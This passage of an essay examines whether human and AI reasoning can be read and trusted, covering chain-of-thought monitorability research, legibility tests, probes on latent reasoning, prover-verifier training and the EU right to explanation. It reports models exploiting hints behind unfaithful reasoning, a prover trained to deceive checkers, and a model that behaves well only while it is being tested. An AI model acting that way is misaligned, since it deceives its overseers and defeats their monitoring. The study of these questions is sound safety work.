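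Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out their reasons from general ideas about what usually causes what. Their best evidence comes from a study in which students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Of those who read a version with a description of a baby's messy crib, 86 percent said the description had increased the extract's emotional impact, but it had made no measurable difference. Students who read a version without the description predicted that it would have almost the same effect that the others reported. If people who haven't had an experience can give the same account of it as people who have, the account probably doesn't depend on looking inward.

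Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study confuses the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper could accurately report comparing the pairs and liking the last one best, without knowing that its position made them like it. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an overseer, who wants to know about hidden causes like this one.

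People do better at describing how they weigh several considerations. Someone choosing a flat, for example, can say how much rent mattered compared with size, and researchers can estimate the same weights from a series of choices. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* puts the usual correlation between stated and estimated weights at 0.40 to 0.70. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86. Squaring their figures shows that the stated weights accounted for between about a third and three quarters of the variation in the estimated ones. Between a third and a half of their participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

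If human explanations are also sometimes unfaithful, it would be unfair to conclude from a machine's unfaithful explanations that it can't reason. But human error doesn't make a machine's explanations more reliable. It also suggests that institutions shouldn't rely on explanations alone, and with people they often don't. When a judge owns shares in a company involved in a case, for example, the court gives the case to another judge rather than asking whether the shares will affect the verdict. Developers can similarly remove a misleading hint from a question. They can also run the same model with and without the hint, a comparison that isn't possible with a shopper, who can make a first choice only once.

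An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful. If a judge reaches a verdict because of a bad mood and then writes a sound legal argument for it, an appeal court can still use the argument to check whether the verdict is right, though the argument is poor evidence of why the judge reached it. People can use a machine's reasoning to check its conclusion in the same way. But if they want to know the machine's aims, they need the reasoning to be faithful, at least about whatever would reveal those aims.

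### Measuring legibility

One inexpensive way to measure legibility is to have another model rate it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) provides a prompt for rating a chain of thought on legibility, roughly whether a person could follow the text, and coverage, roughly whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. One weakness is that the rating model may be able to interpret text that people can't.

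Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tried a more practical test. They gave a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's chain of thought and let it finish the problem. A chain's score is the share of stopping points from which the weaker model gets the right answer. If a chain has ten steps and the weaker model succeeds once it has seen at least four, the chain scores 70 percent. If the weaker model succeeds only after seeing all ten, the chain scores 10 percent. A chain that started by giving the answer would score 100 percent, so Roytburg and colleagues added a second score, which is low when the weaker model's first successes cluster at one stage of the chains.

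They tested about 84,000 reasoning chains from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. GPT-OSS-120B gave the most correct answers (81 percent), but its chains ranked 11th out of 12 for helping weaker models. More accurate models tended to write less helpful chains, though the relationship was loose (a correlation of −0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for the third-highest accuracy, and their chains ranked first and third for helpfulness. Their chains were also among the longest, which suggests that some models' chains are harder to follow because they leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

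In mathematics, chains that were easier to continue were also easier to check. Roytburg and colleagues planted errors in the chains and asked a weak model to find the faulty ones. The higher the average score for continuing a model's chains, the larger the share of chains it flagged that were actually faulty tended to be (a correlation of 0.90). In graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared once they allowed for length. A weak model can recheck a sum, but not a chemistry fact it never learned. A person without the relevant training would presumably have the same difficulty, though Roytburg and colleagues tested only models.

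If legible text helps overseers, latent reasoning should leave them much worse off. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared versions of one small model that reasoned in writing, in continuous internal states, or not at all. They trained each version to exploit hints, then tested how well monitors could tell when a hint had changed its answer.

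In one problem, John writes 20 pages a day, and the model must work out how many days he needs to write three 400-page books. The correct steps are 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60. Suppose a hint says 60, and the model writes 1,200 ÷ 2 = 600 but still answers 60. The mismatch reveals that the model relied on the hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer in mathematics, that answer contradicted the last written step in 79 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent of other cases. In common-sense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen answer in only 26 percent of cases where a hint had changed it, compared with 7 percent of other cases. Readable reasoning therefore helped the monitor in mathematics but hardly at all in common-sense questions.

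The best monitor in most of the tests was a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal numbers. Ferreira and colleagues scored monitors by how often they ranked an answer that a hint had changed above one it had not changed, so guessing scores 0.5. On a new set of mathematics problems, probes scored 0.91 for written reasoning and 0.87 and 0.85 for two kinds of latent reasoning. On new questions about social situations, the scores were 0.76, 0.74 and 0.53, in the same order.

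These results suggest that it may still be possible to monitor a model without the text. But the model had only about a billion weights, and the probes learned from examples that Ferreira and colleagues had already labelled by running each question with and without the hint. An overseer looking for an aim that nobody has thought of has no such labels, but wouldn't need them to recognize "Let's sabotage" in readable reasoning. Probes also require access to a model's internal numbers, which people outside the company usually don't have.

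Davies and Bearman want developers to publish regular measurements. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each of which must hold:

| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model uses a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Raw chains and details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | An average rating from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
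| It reflects what the model computed | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
| Reading it adds something to watching the model's actions | How much better monitors do with the chain than without it |

The last condition is easy to overlook, but if a monitor catches 85 of 100 harmful actions with the chain of thought and 84 without it, developers have little reason to give up anything to keep the chain readable. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each disclosed some of this information, but none had disclosed all of it. They hope that publishing it will make companies reluctant to let monitorability decline. But OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability had declined and released the model anyway, so publishing the information may not be enough to prevent a decline.

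### The price of showing the work

Making a model legible can make it less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using GPT-4-family models and school arithmetic problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to judge.

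They then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger prover was rewarded most for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when it played a helpful role, and of incorrect solutions when it played a sneaky one. The verifier then trained on the prover's new solutions, and the cycle repeated. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is skilled at deceiving people.

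The helpful prover became more accurate over training but remained less accurate than the model rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". DeepSeek saw a similar loss when it rewarded its smaller model for staying in one language. The gap may not be permanent, since the helpful prover's accuracy was still improving in later rounds. These models were weak by today's standards, and nobody knows how large the gap would be for current ones.

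Training of this kind could also damage the evidence that Pachocki wants to protect. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a chain of thought for its style may make it less faithful, because the model learns what its reasoning should look like. One solution is to leave the chain of thought alone and train the model to write a separate explanation for readers. The prover's method suits such explanations because Kirchner and colleagues want a solution that people can check, however the model found it.

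However, some direct training may be safe. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that rewarding monitorability improved it, both in models that had lost some of it and in models that had not, and links the improvement to gains in faithfulness. It is unknown whether the gains would survive further training.

### Judgements without steps

Legibility might be worth a small loss of accuracy if legible reasoning were generally better. Writing steps does help models with long problems, and stating an argument aloud lets other people find its mistakes. But some good judgements do not come from steps that anyone could state. Kulveit's *Limits to Legibility* uses AlphaGo as an example. One part of the program searches through possible moves, producing sequences of positions that a person can follow. Another part, a neural network, uses what it learned from a huge number of earlier games to estimate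 how promising each position is. AlphaGo could show some sequences that agree with the estimate, but these would explain very little about where the estimate came from.

Human experts are in a similar position. Kulveit thinks that a Go grandmaster who played only the moves that were easiest to justify would become a much weaker player. Demanding reasons can also encourage people to invent them. In one of Kulveit's examples, a person feels that a productivity system won't suit a friend. When asked why, the person cites research from Twitter, then gives up when the friend points out that the research is weak. The feeling might still have been right, since it came from experience with many people and not from the research.

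Kulveit would prefer the adviser to admit that the judgement has no clear steps, and to say that it comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time. This is legible information about the judgement's source, and a listener can use it much as Goldman's novice uses an expert's record. But the listener also needs to know how often the system fails overall, because if it fails for 70 percent of people, someone who always predicts failure will be right 70 percent of the time without knowing anything about the friend.

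Kulveit still thinks that society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. The examples count against a general rule that better-explained judgements are better. They don't weaken the safety case for readable reasoning, since an overseer might reasonably accept a less capable system in exchange for knowing what it is trying to do. That trade would bring little in Go, where the rules fix the aim, but it might be well worth making for an agent with access to a company's computers.

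### Reasons that people can contest

Reasons can help a person who is refused a loan contest the decision. Even if a bank's program decides 98 percent of 10,000 applications correctly, it gets 200 wrong. If the bank tells a wrongly refused applicant only that the program is 98 percent accurate, she has nothing specific to dispute. But if it tells her that it refused her because of a missed payment, she may be able to prove that the payment belonged to someone with the same name.

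This argument holds even if explanations don't make the program more accurate. Many people would think it wrong to exercise power over someone who has no way to respond, even if the bank corrected very few decisions. Courts give written reasons partly so that people can respond, and the losing side can accept that a court had the right to decide without agreeing with the decision. It is harder to accept a machine's right to decide when nobody can examine its reasoning.

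Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If they think the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The right to explanation applies to the same category of systems, so it may be of little practical use before those dates.

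An older right comes from EU data protection law. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a good enough explanation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result.

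Suppose a bank uses a program to score loan applicants and lends to anyone who scores at least 600. An applicant with a missed payment scores 580. Without the missed payment she would score 615, and with £2,000 more income she would score 590. The useful explanation is that she was refused because of the missed payment and that the extra income wouldn't have changed the decision. She doesn't need to know the program's arithmetic, and the program need not have reasoned in words. But the explanation must be true of the program. If the bank made up a plausible reason about her income, she might spend a year earning more and be refused again. An independent examiner could test the explanation by removing the missed payment from her application and running the program again.

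This kind of legibility is quite different from a readable chain of thought. It covers one decision and a few facts about one person, and it would not reveal a hidden aim. A full chain of thought might be too long for an applicant to use and might leave out the fact that mattered. Banks could therefore give applicants reasons they can contest even if latent reasoning completely replaced written steps.

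### Metformin

A common reply is that people already trust many things they can't explain. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Chess players also study computer moves they can't always understand, because the programs are plainly better than they are. If testing can justify trust in a drug or a chess program, it could also justify trust in a machine that diagnoses illness.

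The reply is right about trust in results. A patient choosing between a well-tested drug with an unknown mechanism and an untested one with an elegant explanation should take the tested one. The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats had a convincing explanation, but patients who took them died more often.

But Carter doesn't dismiss legibility. Metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and Carter doubts that discoveries by machines will fit as easily into laboratories, clinics and regulation. People may be unable to use a discovery they can't interpret at all.

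Metformin is also a poor comparison for a machine with goals. A drug has no goals and can't detect that it is in a trial, so it should act in much the same way afterwards. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently later, and its developers may replace it with a new version within months. Testing a model's reliability is therefore a weaker substitute for reading its reasoning when the concern is its goals.

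The comparison also doesn't remove the need for reasons that people can contest. A doctor who prescribes metformin can't fully explain how it works, but can say that the patient's blood sugar is too high and that the drug lowered blood sugar in trials. The patient can ask for another blood test, point out a kidney problem that makes the drug risky, or refuse to take it. The applicant whom the bank turned down can't refuse the decision, so she needs a reason she can check even more than the patient does.
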